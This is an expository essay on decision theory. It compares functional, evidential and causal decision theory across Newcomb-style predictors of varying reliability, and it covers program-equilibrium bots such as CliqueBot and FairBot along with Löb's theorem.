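The agent can sometimes prove that a relabelling holds. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post imagined an agent in a red room and its twin in a blue room. The agent is written in the programming language C. The twin is written in "c", which is the same language with capital and small letters swapped. The agent can reason as follows:

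1. Suppose that my program cooperates in the red room. There is then a record of every step that led to this.
2. If I swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record, every step is still legal. My program therefore also cooperates in the blue room.
3. Translating a program from C into c doesn't change what it does, so my twin cooperates too.

The same steps show that if the agent defects, its twin defects. The agent therefore compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. The second step would fail if the program treated the colours differently, such as by always defecting in blue rooms. So a relabelling can be false, even though people are free to choose which one to try.

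Which one they try can affect the payoffs, as loops (2026) shows in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*. Each of 1,000 identical deterministic agents can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000. Since the agents all act alike, either everyone volunteers and loses $1 or nobody volunteers and everyone gets nothing, so they should not volunteer.

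Now each agent learns its own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. According to loops, an FDT agent that imagines changing only its output for its own number wouldn't volunteer, because it would treat the others as independent, since their inputs differ. An FDT agent that chooses a whole policy can do better. For example, the policy "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does" pays about $999,000 on average. Many policies are equally good, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how to choose between them, but identical agents could all break the tie the same way.

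Another relabelling pairs "I am number 7" with "I am number 12" and leaves the outputs unchanged. If it holds for every pair of numbers, all the agents act alike and volunteering costs everyone $1, as before. It fails if the agents follow the policy in which only number 1 volunteers. So whether it holds depends on the policy the agents are still trying to choose.

### The four steps and the evidence

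An agent that follows pragmatic FDT decides in four steps:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and the expected payoff. This is the baseline.
2. It looks for relabellings between its own decision process and other parts of the world that are likely to hold.
3. For each one, it finds the decision rule with the highest expected payoff, assuming that the other process changes to match. It allows for the chance that the relabelling is false, in which case the world behaves as CDT assumed.
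4. A relabelling is exploitable if its best rule beats the baseline. The agent uses the exploitable relabelling with the highest expected payoff, or follows CDT if it finds none.

The third step needs a probability, and the proposal ranks the evidence for one roughly from the cheapest and most certain to the most expensive and least certain:

| Evidence | Example | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
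| Identity or near-identity | A faithful simulation of the agent | Hardly any |
| Same code on different machines | One program on two computers | A hardware fault or a difference in timing |
| Different code for the same task | Bubble sort and quicksort | A difference outside that task |
| Agreement on part of their behaviour | Two negotiators who react alike to a low offer | Different reactions to everything else |
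| Black-box testing | A search for any input on which the two differ | An input that nobody tried |
| A check of a predictor's record | Randomised trials of her forecasts | A superficial sign that happened to work |

In black-box testing, the agent can't see inside the other process, so it tries varied inputs to find one on which the two processes give different outputs. If it finds none, it provisionally treats them as equivalent over the inputs it tested. This is less demanding than the provability view, under which an agent can't use the lemma about `agent2()` unless it can prove it. An agent that follows pragmatic FDT could test `agent2()` on thousands of other problems and act on a high probability that the lemma is true.

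Under the proposal, an agent's decisions still depend on which relabellings it finds. Two agents facing the same predictor may decide differently because only one discovers the relabelling, and both can be deciding legitimately under the proposal. The proposal also includes the caveat that an agent might run into contradictions, like those in proof search, if it assumed it could always find a true relabelling.

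### What the baseline implies in Newcomb's problem

The proposal includes no calculation for Newcomb's problem, but we can derive one from the four steps. Let p be the probability that the relabelling between the agent and the predictor holds. Let q be the probability that CDT's baseline assigns to the opaque box being full. The payoffs to compare are:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × q × $1,000,000
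- Baseline, which is two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better if p(1 − q) is greater than 0.001. The probability that the relabelling holds must therefore be higher if the agent already expects the box to be full:

| Baseline probability that the box is full (q) | One-boxing beats the baseline if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 or higher | No value is high enough |

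The last row looks wrong. Suppose thousands of agents with the same software have taken one box, and the predictor filled the box for 99.95% of them. A new agent therefore sets q at 0.9995, and it is 99% sure that the relabelling holds. It values one-boxing at $999,995 and the baseline at $1,000,500, so it takes both boxes. But if the relabelling holds, the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. Two-boxing is then worth only 0.01 × $999,500 + $1,000 = $10,995. By basing q on the earlier one-boxers' results, the agent gives up about $989,000 in expected value.

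The agent mistakenly uses the relabelling to evaluate one-boxing but not two-boxing. If it uses the relabelling for both, two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and one-boxing is better whenever p is above 0.001, whatever q is. This agrees with the earlier threshold of 50.05% accuracy for an imperfect predictor. If her forecast is no better than a coin toss when the relabelling fails, her accuracy is (1 + p)/2, which is above 50.05% when p is above 0.001.

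The same mistake can make an agent defect against an exact copy. Suppose it expects the copy to cooperate with probability 0.6. The baseline for defecting is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. It therefore defects even if it is certain of the relabelling, and so does its copy.

The proposal recommends cooperation here because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. That comparison suggests the baseline could instead be what the agent would get if it and its copies all followed CDT. On this reading, the box is empty whenever the relabelling holds and the agent takes both boxes, so the threshold is again 0.001. This is the better rule, but it makes the baseline depend on which processes are copies, so an agent can't calculate the baseline before looking for relabellings.

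### Whether exploitability excludes the economy

The proposal deals with MacAskill's economy example by requiring relabellings to be exploitable. The agent must understand how changing its own decision rule would change the world under the relabelling, and must gain from that change. Nobody has suggested a plausible relabelling of this kind between a person's brain and the US economy.

Requiring that the agent gain doesn't exclude the economy by itself, because the possible gain is so large. Suppose the agent can take $1,000 or leave it. On some relabelling, leaving it corresponds to an extra $1 trillion of national income, which the agent values as much as its own. Leaving the money then beats the baseline if the relabelling has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. An opposite relabelling, on which taking the $1,000 corresponds to the extra income, may be just as probable.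 The two would cancel out if the agent weighed them together, but in the fourth step it adopts only the best one.

The second step protects the agent by admitting only relabellings that are likely to hold. Which of those are worth using depends on whether the agent can exploit them. The economy is excluded only if the agent can tell a real relabelling from one invented to fit the facts.

Made-up relabellings are easy to find in a small set of cases. Suppose the agent's function returns 1 for five inputs and 2 for five others. If we may pair its inputs with another process's inputs however we like, the function matches any process that gives each of two outputs five times. Of the 1,024 ways to assign two outputs to ten inputs, 252 do this, so about a quarter would count as copies. If we must fix the pairing of inputs in advance and may choose only what the outputs mean, just 2 match.

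New inputs are an even stricter test. If an unrelated process gives each output half the time, a relabelling that fits the first ten inputs has about one chance in a million of fitting the next twenty. An agent that fixes its relabelling first and tests it afterwards will reject almost every accidental match with the economy. Testing is harder in practice, because there is no relabelling to test unless someone can say in advance which state of the economy corresponds to being offered two boxes.

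MacAskill could still stipulate that the match is exact, accidental and true of every input. A pragmatic FDT agent that knew this would have to treat the economy as a copy, so the definition does not solve the problem in principle. But the agent could hardly know this. If the economy kept matching the agent in tests, coincidence would become a poor explanation, and the agent should suspect that something in the economy was modelling it, such as a firm that trades on forecasts of its behaviour. That firm would be a predictor, and taking it into account would not be absurd.

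An independent calculator on the other side of the universe passes the same tests because its builders wanted it to add, and each sum has only one correct answer. The engineer who translates `agent()` into another language also has a reason to preserve its outputs. In both cases, we can explain why the match should extend to inputs that nobody has tried. We have no such explanation for the economy. A relabelling only describes the match, so an agent that wants to exclude accidental copies in principle must also require an explanation for it.

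## Predictors that use simplified models, arguments or statistical signs

Few real predictors compute the same function as the people or programs they predict. A waiter may correctly guess a regular customer's order most of the time without reconstructing how the customer decides. Such a predictor's answer sometimes differs from the agent's, so the two aren't functionally equivalent, but the prediction may still depend on the agent's decision to some degree.

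*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) notes that one way to predict an agent is to put a replica of it in a replica of its situation and see what the replica does. The replica might be an atom-by-atom duplicate, a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus, or just another person in the same position. Some of these are much more reliable than others, but Lewis shows that even a very poor replica can make decision theories disagree.

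### How reliable the predictor has to be

Taking one box means giving up $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000. It is worth doing if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001.

EDT's recommendation depends on how much more probable the million is given one-boxing than given two-boxing. A predictor with accuracy R fills the box with probability R for one-boxers and 1 − R for two-boxers, a difference of 2R − 1. EDT recommends one-boxing when this difference exceeds 0.001, which requires R to be above 50.05%. Lewis gives the threshold for any payoffs as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

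R can be the average of two different accuracies. Neal imagines a predictor who is right about only 20% of one-boxers but 90% of two-boxers, an average of 55%. One-boxers then have a 20% chance of a million and two-boxers a 10% chance, so EDT recommends taking one box even though the opaque box is probably empty either way. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take one box.

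FDT's choice depends on how much more probable the million is if the agent's function returns 1 instead of 2. Suppose a share s of the predictor's forecasts depend on that function and always match its output, while the rest would be the same whatever it returned. The difference in probability is then s, so one-boxing is better when s is above 0.001. The same threshold applies to a relabelling that holds with probability s.

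Both theories therefore require a gap of more than 0.001, but they differ in how much of the predictor's accuracy counts towards it. If she is right 80% of the time, EDT's gap is 0.6, while FDT's gap is s, which could be anything from 0 to 0.6 if her other forecasts are no worse than chance.

With the usual payoffs, FDT and EDT disagree about this predictor only if s is almost zero. The difference matters more if the transparent box holds $500,000. EDT then recommends taking one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above 75%, and FDT only if s is above 0.5. If 30% of the predictor's forecasts depend on the agent's function, EDT recommends one box and FDT recommends two.

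### Five kinds of predictor

With the usual payoffs, the verdicts are:

| How she predicts | Code substitution | Provable equivalence | FDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that matches the agent on this choice | Two boxes | One, if the agent can prove the match | One | One |
| A coarse model that sometimes errs | Two | Usually two | One, if s is above 0.001 | One, if her accuracy is above 50.05% |
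| A proof about the agent | Two | Two, if the agent can compute her forecast first | One | One, unless the agent has computed her forecast |
| Shrewd judgement of character | Two | Two | One, if s is above 0.001 | One, if her accuracy is above 50.05% |
| A guess from nationality | Two | Two | Usually two | One, unless the agent knows its nationality and her rule |

Code substitution gives the same answer for all of these predictors because none of them contains the agent's code. The exception is when a modeller describes the predictor as a call to `agent()` followed by a random error, but this description assumes the dependence in dispute. The entry "Two" in the provable equivalence column assumes that an agent without definite payoffs can at least compare the actions case by case.

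A model can predict an agent's choice in one problem even if it can't predict anything else the agent does. Suppose that `agent()` has a million lines of code for playing chess and answering letters, and a short routine for Newcomb's problem. A predictor who translates only the routine predicts the choice correctly. A proof-searching agent needs to prove only that her program and the translation give the same output on Newcomb's problem, so the proof doesn't have to cover the chess code. In FDT, too, only the function's output for this problem matters.

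A coarse model omits something that occasionally matters. Suppose the routine weighs ten considerations, the model includes the seven most important, and its forecast is wrong for one agent in ten. The agent can't prove that the model matches it. If one of the three missing considerations decides the agent's choice, the forecast won't change with that choice. For any particular agent, the model either follows the decision or doesn't, and s is the agent's probability that it does. An agent that knows it reasons in an unusual way should therefore use a lower s than the model's overall record suggests. An EDT agent should lower its estimate of R for the same reason.

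### A weaker predictor who reasons about the agent

A predictor can also prove what the agent will do, even with much less computing power than the agent. In 2010, Drescher posed the problem now known as "Agent simulates predictor", which involves such a predictor.

The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole reasoning process before it chooses. It does so and learns what is in the opaque box. Since the contents now seem fixed, it takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow every step, but she can see from the agent's code that it will take both boxes whatever she predicts. She therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't run the predictor might have got $1,000,000.

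*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two formal systems, Peano arithmetic and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory). ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. The agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

In the case that goes well, the predictor searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches ZFC up to some length. The agent can't run the predictor's search, which has no limit, but it can reason about it:

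1. If I return 1, a record of my run is a proof of this in Peano arithmetic. The predictor will find it and fill the box.
2. If the predictor finds a proof that I return 1, then I do return 1, because Peano arithmetic is sound.
3. So the box is full exactly when I return 1, and returning 1 pays $1,000,000.

If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a larger payoff. It takes one box, and the box is full.

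The case that goes badly swaps the systems. The predictor searches ZFC up to some length, and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor's search is now finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove its result by recording it:

| Forecast | What the agent can prove | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 | Takes both |
| Both boxes | Taking both boxes pays $1,000, and it finds nothing better | Takes both |

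The predictor can work through this table in ZFC. She proves that the agent will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same result for idealised players, where the predictor has a halting oracle and the agent has a stronger one that can also answer questions about programs that use halting oracles.

So the two cases differ in more than computing power. In the good case, the agent trusts the predictor's axioms, so it can prove that her forecast will match its choice. In the bad case, it can't prove that ZFC is consistent. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that two-boxing could then be the right response, since an inconsistent predictor could "prove" anything about the agent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing pays $0 and doesn't prove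 that it pays $1,000,000.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts a game, which Slepnev described in 2011, where the same weakness lets a human beat a computer agent. The human and the agent, which can fully simulate the human, each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. An agent that simulates the human and treats the result as fixed will write whatever brings the total to 10. A human who knows this can write 9, leaving the agent with 1.

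EDT and FDT agents choose differently once they have computed the forecast. An EDT agent then knows what is in the box, so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents and it takes both boxes. An FDT agent can still suppose that its function returns 1 and that the predictor's proof comes out differently. Neal notes that Yudkowsky and Soares would take only one box even if both were transparent.

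An EDT or proof-searching agent could avoid the loss by deciding what to compute before it computes anything, since running the predictor leads to $1,000 and not running her can lead to $1,000,000. A simple rule against running predictors is also easy for a weak predictor to reason about, unlike the details of a huge simulation. But the rule doesn't help an agent that sees the forecast by accident. It also depends on the predictor being reliable about this agent. No weak predictor can be right about every strong agent, because a strong agent could run her and do the opposite of what she predicts.

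### Judging character

A shrewd judge of character predicts what an agent will do from how it talks, what it has done before and what its friends think of it, without running a model or proving anything. Some of these signs, such as a reputation for turning down easy money, result from the way the agent decides, while others, such as an accent, do not. So s is probably above zero, but nobody has a method for measuring it.

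Very high accuracy would be evidence of a large s. Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that reliably predicting a person's choice is a "you-complete" problem, meaning that anyone who can do it must have a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of that person. Neal agrees that accuracy near 99.99% would require simulating thoughts, since a person's choice may depend on which memory comes to mind or whether a pencil breaks. Accuracy of 80% is much weaker evidence, because statistical signs alone could account for it.

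The agent would learn more from practice games with toy money. It could choose arbitrarily, for example by adding up the digits of its phone number and taking one box if the total is even. A predictor who simulates the agent would still be right, while one who looks only at nationality would make the same forecast every time. But if the true s is near the threshold, the agent would need about two million rounds of each choice to distinguish a gap of 0.001 from chance. A predictor who judges character might also do better with real money, because the agent then has a reason to decide in its usual way.

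### A predictor who looks only at nationality

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most ways of predicting an agent involve nothing like running its algorithm. Perhaps Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. Suppose that 500 Scottish and 500 English people play. Of the Scots, 80% take one box, and of the English, 80% take both. The predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else:

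| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish (box full) | 400 people with $1,000,000 each | 100 people with $1,001,000 each |
| English (box empty) | 100 people with $0 each | 400 people with $1,000 each |

The predictor predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers correctly. One-boxers get $800,000 on average and two-boxers get $201,000, but within each nationality, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

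An FDT agent takes both boxes, since a different decision wouldn't have changed where it was born. A CDT agent that commits to a policy can do better only if it commits before the predictor gets her information. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* makes the same point about a predictor who examines the agent's DNA at birth.

An EDT agent takes one box if it doesn't know its nationality or doesn't know how the predictor uses it. If it knows that it is Scottish and that the predictor fills the box for Scots, it is already certain of the million and takes both boxes. Neal identifies such a case in a published story about an oracle called Cassandra, who asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty.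 A predictor who wants EDT agents to stay uncertain has to use a trait they are less likely to know about themselves than nationality, such as brain volume or a gene variant.

MacAskill sees FDT's verdict as a serious problem because the intuition in favour of one-boxing, which was supposed to motivate the theory, doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. An experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky, which Neal describes, supports this. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their next choice from their earlier answers, and that it had been right about most previous participants. 65% took one box, though they had no reason to think that the program was simulating them. The program didn't actually exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar.

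Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in such cases. This is a reasonable answer because, as the table shows, a Scot who takes both boxes loses nothing by it. But FDT's supporters can then no longer argue for one-boxing just by pointing out that one-boxers are richer, since one-boxers are richer here too. They have to say that the money depends on the decision, and so they need an account of s.

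### Copies in the predictor's survey

FDT's verdict also depends on how the predictor learned what Scots do. According to Neal, the predictor would in practice have to put a sample of people in what they believed was a real Newcomb problem and watch what they did. Some of those people may decide in the same way as the agent, in which case the sample contains copies of it.

Suppose that 40% of Scots share the agent's decision function, and that the predictor fills the opaque box for Scots if most of the Scots in her sample took only one box. If the function returns 1, 80% of Scots take one box, and she fills the opaque box. If it returns 2, only 40% do, and she leaves the opaque box empty for every Scot. Her forecast depends entirely on what the agent's function returns, even though she has never examined the agent, so an FDT agent takes one box.

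If fewer than 30% of Scots share the function, a change in its output can't reverse the majority, and s is zero. An agent that doesn't know the figures can't assume that s is zero. If it considers every possible split among the other Scots equally likely, s is roughly the share of Scots who have its function. FDT then recommends taking one box if that share is more than about one in a thousand.

Therefore, s may be nonzero even when the predictor uses a statistical sign. The agent's nationality doesn't depend on its function, but the rule that connects nationality to the forecast may depend on it. MacAskill's other examples are similar. A predictor might base her forecast on the agent's past choices, which may be earlier outputs of the same function. Or she might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind, which works only if she knows something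 about how the agent responds to colours.

### The case for counting every correlation

EDT avoids these complications. Anyone betting on how much a one-boxer will receive from a predictor that is 80% accurate should expect $800,000, whether the predictor uses a simulation, a survey or a gene. An EDT agent uses the same estimate when making its own choice. It doesn't have to find its copies, decide how similar a model must be, or suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have.

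The smoking lesion is the main reason for wanting less than this. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the agent who does best overall takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. If the predictor looks at nationality, the problem has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem and the causal structure of the smoking lesion.

EDT may handle the smoking lesion better than its critics suppose. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says that EDT and CDT agree about this case, and that cases where EDT departs from causal reasoning are harder to find than people realise. The usual explanation is that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent that notices the desire already has evidence that it has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. For the same reason, an agent that knows it is Scottish ignores the correlation between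 one-boxing and a full box.

That leaves signs that the agent can't observe in itself. Suppose that the agent doesn't know its nationality, but would take both boxes whether it found out that it was Scottish or English. It seems that it should then take both without finding out. Neal quotes a similar argument from the philosopher John Pollock, about a gene that the agent could pay to have tested. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replies that the agent faces a different problem before and after the test. Its choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, so different choices can be rational before and after. Assuming that only causes matter would amount to assuming that EDT is wrong.

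Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it means that the agent leaves $1,000 behind only because it doesn't know a certain fact, even though learning that fact would give it no reason to leave the money, whatever the fact turned out to be. Neal illustrates this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one forecast for a whole population and fills everyone's opaque box if the majority will take only that box. The agent knows that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. If it considers itself typical and had no prior view about the majority, it will think the box is 80% likely to be full if it takes one box and 20% likely if it takes both, so EDT recommends one box. Yet everybody finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. An FDT agent would again ask how many of the others share its function.

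### Whether a tiny change can reverse the advice

MacAskill's next objection is that FDT distinguishes sharply between predictors and mere correlations, although no such sharp distinction exists in the world. Suppose that a gene makes people take one box and also, by some other route, puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the money is there because somebody checks for the gene to predict who will take one box and rewards those people, FDT's supporters would presumably switch to one box, but it seems arbitrary that a second person's presence should matter so much. MacAskill also argues that if the gene's mechanism were changed little by little until it became a full predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point have to switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

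If the second person only checks for the gene, her action would be the same whatever the agent's decision function returned, so FDT recommends taking both boxes with or without her. She affects this recommendation only if she works out how someone with that gene would decide, or relies on a survey that includes the agent's copies.

The decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT accepts that the advice changes along the way, and says that it changes more than once:

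| Predictor | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at nationality | Two boxes | The agent's decision rule doesn't select its nationality |
| Shrewd human judge | Usually two | Gut instinct can detect only so much |
| Full simulation | One | The simulation does whatever the agent does |
| Full simulation of an agent that can tell whether it is simulated | One if simulated, two if real | The agent gets $1,001,000 |

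On this view, each change happens where the agent gains or loses a way to influence the forecast. Scots who understand the nationality predictor will also start taking both boxes and still find the million, though this works only if the predictor never repeats her survey.

The advice about the human judge is also doubtful. The proposal expects her to predict two-boxing correctly, which leaves the agent with $1,000. If she would also have predicted one-boxing correctly, the agent has given up $999,000. Two-boxing is right only if fewer than one in a thousand of her forecasts depend on how the agent decides, which seems too few for a good judge of character.

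With a graded s, the jump is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a thousand small changes turn the gene's mechanism into a simulator, and each raises s by 0.001. At the start, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. After one change, the two choices are equally good, and after two, taking one box is better by $1,000. The advice still switches at a particular point, but the difference between the choices is small there, and the advantage of one-boxing grows steadily to $999,000. EDT's advice switches in the same way at an accuracy of 50.05%, and a shopper's choice between two shops can switch when one cuts its price by a cent.

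If a predictor is deterministic and the agent knows exactly how she works, s can jump, because her forecast either would have been different (s = 1) or wouldn't (s = 0). A tiny change to her machinery can then reverse FDT's recommendation with almost a million dollars at stake. The reversal isn't arbitrary if the change really disconnects her forecast from the agent's function, as cutting one thin wire can disconnect a lamp from its switch.

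It is harder to say what determines the value of s. Although s has a clear meaning if the predictor runs the agent's code in 30% of cases and checks a gene in the rest, it has no agreed meaning when a single process resembles the agent's reasoning in some ways and not in others, as at most of the stages in MacAskill's sequence. Treating s as a matter of degree mostly answers the objection about jumps, but FDT still has no way to calculate the quantity its advice depends on.

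### Agents that decide partly at random

Prediction errors can also come from randomness in the agent's choice. Suppose `agent()` takes one box with probability p, and the predictor runs an exact copy of its code. If the copy makes its own random draw, the two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 if p is 0.9 and 0.5 if p is 0.5. They are certain to agree only if they share the draw, for example by reading the same list of random digits.

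With separate draws, what the agent and its copy still have in common is p. The opaque box is full with probability p, and the agent adds the $1,000 with probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff is

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

The average payoff is highest when p is 1. A shared draw gives the same average, although it rules out payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0. An agent can therefore treat its choice of p as made in both places, even though the action it draws occurs in only one.

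An agent's action may be no evidence of what was predicted. In an example from Neal, half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but can't foresee anyone's random draw, so she is right 80% of the time. An agent that has settled on 0.8 knows that the opaque box is full whichever action it draws. But if it would therefore ignore the draw and take both boxes, it doesn't really take one box with probability 0.8, and a predictor who understands the agent will leave the opaque box empty.

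An agent can gain slightly by randomizing its choice. Neal considers a predictor who simulates the agent three times, with separate random draws, and goes by the majority. The agent does best by taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. A single two-boxing simulation can't change the majority, and the real agent occasionally gets the extra $1,000. The average gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it shows that the agent and its simulations needn't always act alike for the agent to do well.

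Randomness has also been suggested as a way to prevent spurious proofs. If the agent has a small chance of acting at random, it can never prove that it won't take some action. It could then compare its average payoff when it randomly takes one box with its average payoff when it randomly takes both. This works if the same random event determines both the prediction and the choice. If the two are randomized separately, a random change in the choice leaves the prediction unchanged, and the agent finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, as a CDT agent does. A programmer could connect every copy of the agent to the same source of randomness, but would first have to find all the copies, and could then replace each with a call to `agent()` instead.

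## What program games show about matching code and matching behaviour

Game theorists have also encountered the problem of the rewritten copy in program games, where they proved how much players can lose from it and how to avoid it. In a program game, people submit programs to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses an action. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different program.

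The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma that the programs play only once. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. If the programs couldn't read each other's code, each would always get 1 more by defecting. Because they can, a program can make its cooperation depend on its opponent's code.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

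The simplest way to do this is to compare texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent is identical to my own source code, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. If both people submit it, each gets 2. If one person submits something else, the other's CliqueBot defects and that person gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

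If one of the two people calls the input `other` instead of `opponent`, each program finds that the other's text differs from its own and defects, so both people get 1. An added comment or an extra space has the same effect. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each invented a version of CliqueBot in the 1980s. Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee used the language of recursion theory, a branch of logic. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, point out that the two versions would have defected against each other.

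The renamed program follows the same rule as CliqueBot but computes a different function, because each cooperates with a different text. We can also rewrite CliqueBot without changing its function. Suppose CliqueBot3 has new variable names but still checks for the text of the original CliqueBot. It then gives the same answer as CliqueBot for every opponent. When the two meet, CliqueBot3 cooperates because its opponent's text matches the original. The original defects because CliqueBot3's text doesn't match, so the original gets 3 and its functionally equivalent copy gets 0.

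A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other texts to accept, but would have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with. Looser text tests can accept programs that defect. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

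### Simulating the opponent

A program could instead ignore the text and find out what the opponent does:

```
MirrorBot(opponent):
    return opponent(MirrorBot)
```

MirrorBot runs its opponent's program with MirrorBot's own code as the input, then makes the same move. It defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates. But if both people submit MirrorBot, the first run has to wait for a second, which has to wait for a third, and so on, so no run ever returns an answer. Rewriting one of the programs doesn't help, since the rewritten version also starts by running its opponent.

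### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for a proof instead of running the opponent:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves that opponent
       cooperates with FairBot, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is harder to see what two FairBots do against each other. Each seems to need a proof that the other cooperates, and that proof seems to need a proof that the first cooperates, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either guessed wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

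Two FairBots cooperate, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which Peano arithmetic proves P whenever it proves "if P is provable, then P". Slepnev's example of a spurious proof also relies on this theorem.

Suppose that one person writes FairBot1 in BASIC and another writes FairBot2 in Python. Let A be the statement that FairBot1 cooperates with FairBot2, and let B be the statement that FairBot2 cooperates with FairBot1. By the definition of FairBot, A is true if and only if B is provable, and B is true if and only if A is provable. Then:

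1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
2. Because B is provable, A is true. Because A is provable, B is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves the statement in this line.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and each person gets 2. The argument relies on the rule each program follows and doesn't require their texts to match. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs don't need the same axioms either. The programs still cooperate if one assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it is inconsistent.

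The theorem can lead to bad outcomes just as well as good ones. CupodBot defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same four lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two CupodBots defect against each other. The outcome depends on which action the program requires a proof for.

Unlike Slepnev's agent, FairBot can safely prove what it will do itself, because it never considers what would happen if it defected. It therefore makes no comparison of payoffs that such a proof could make unreliable.

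### Responding only to behaviour

FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent, a program whose action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and certain simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two opponents provably act alike against every program, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it cooperates with itself and defects against CliqueBot3. They also prove that the result of a match between two modal agents depends only on the logical formulas that define them, and they wrote software that computes these results.

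FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, since much of the world behaves like CooperateBot. For example, a cold virus could in principle mutate into something worse and usually doesn't, but nobody thinks they owe it cooperation in return.

Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. To prove how the opponent plays against DefectBot, it needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, it couldn't rule out that FairBot finds a false proof that DefectBot cooperates.

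Some test of this kind is necessary. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot and considers only how the opponent acts towards it.

### Proof searches that end

As defined above, FairBot can't run on a computer, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Critch's version, FairBot_k, looks only at proofs of up to k characters. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects. A large k might seem to fail too, because a proof about that search might itself need more than k characters.

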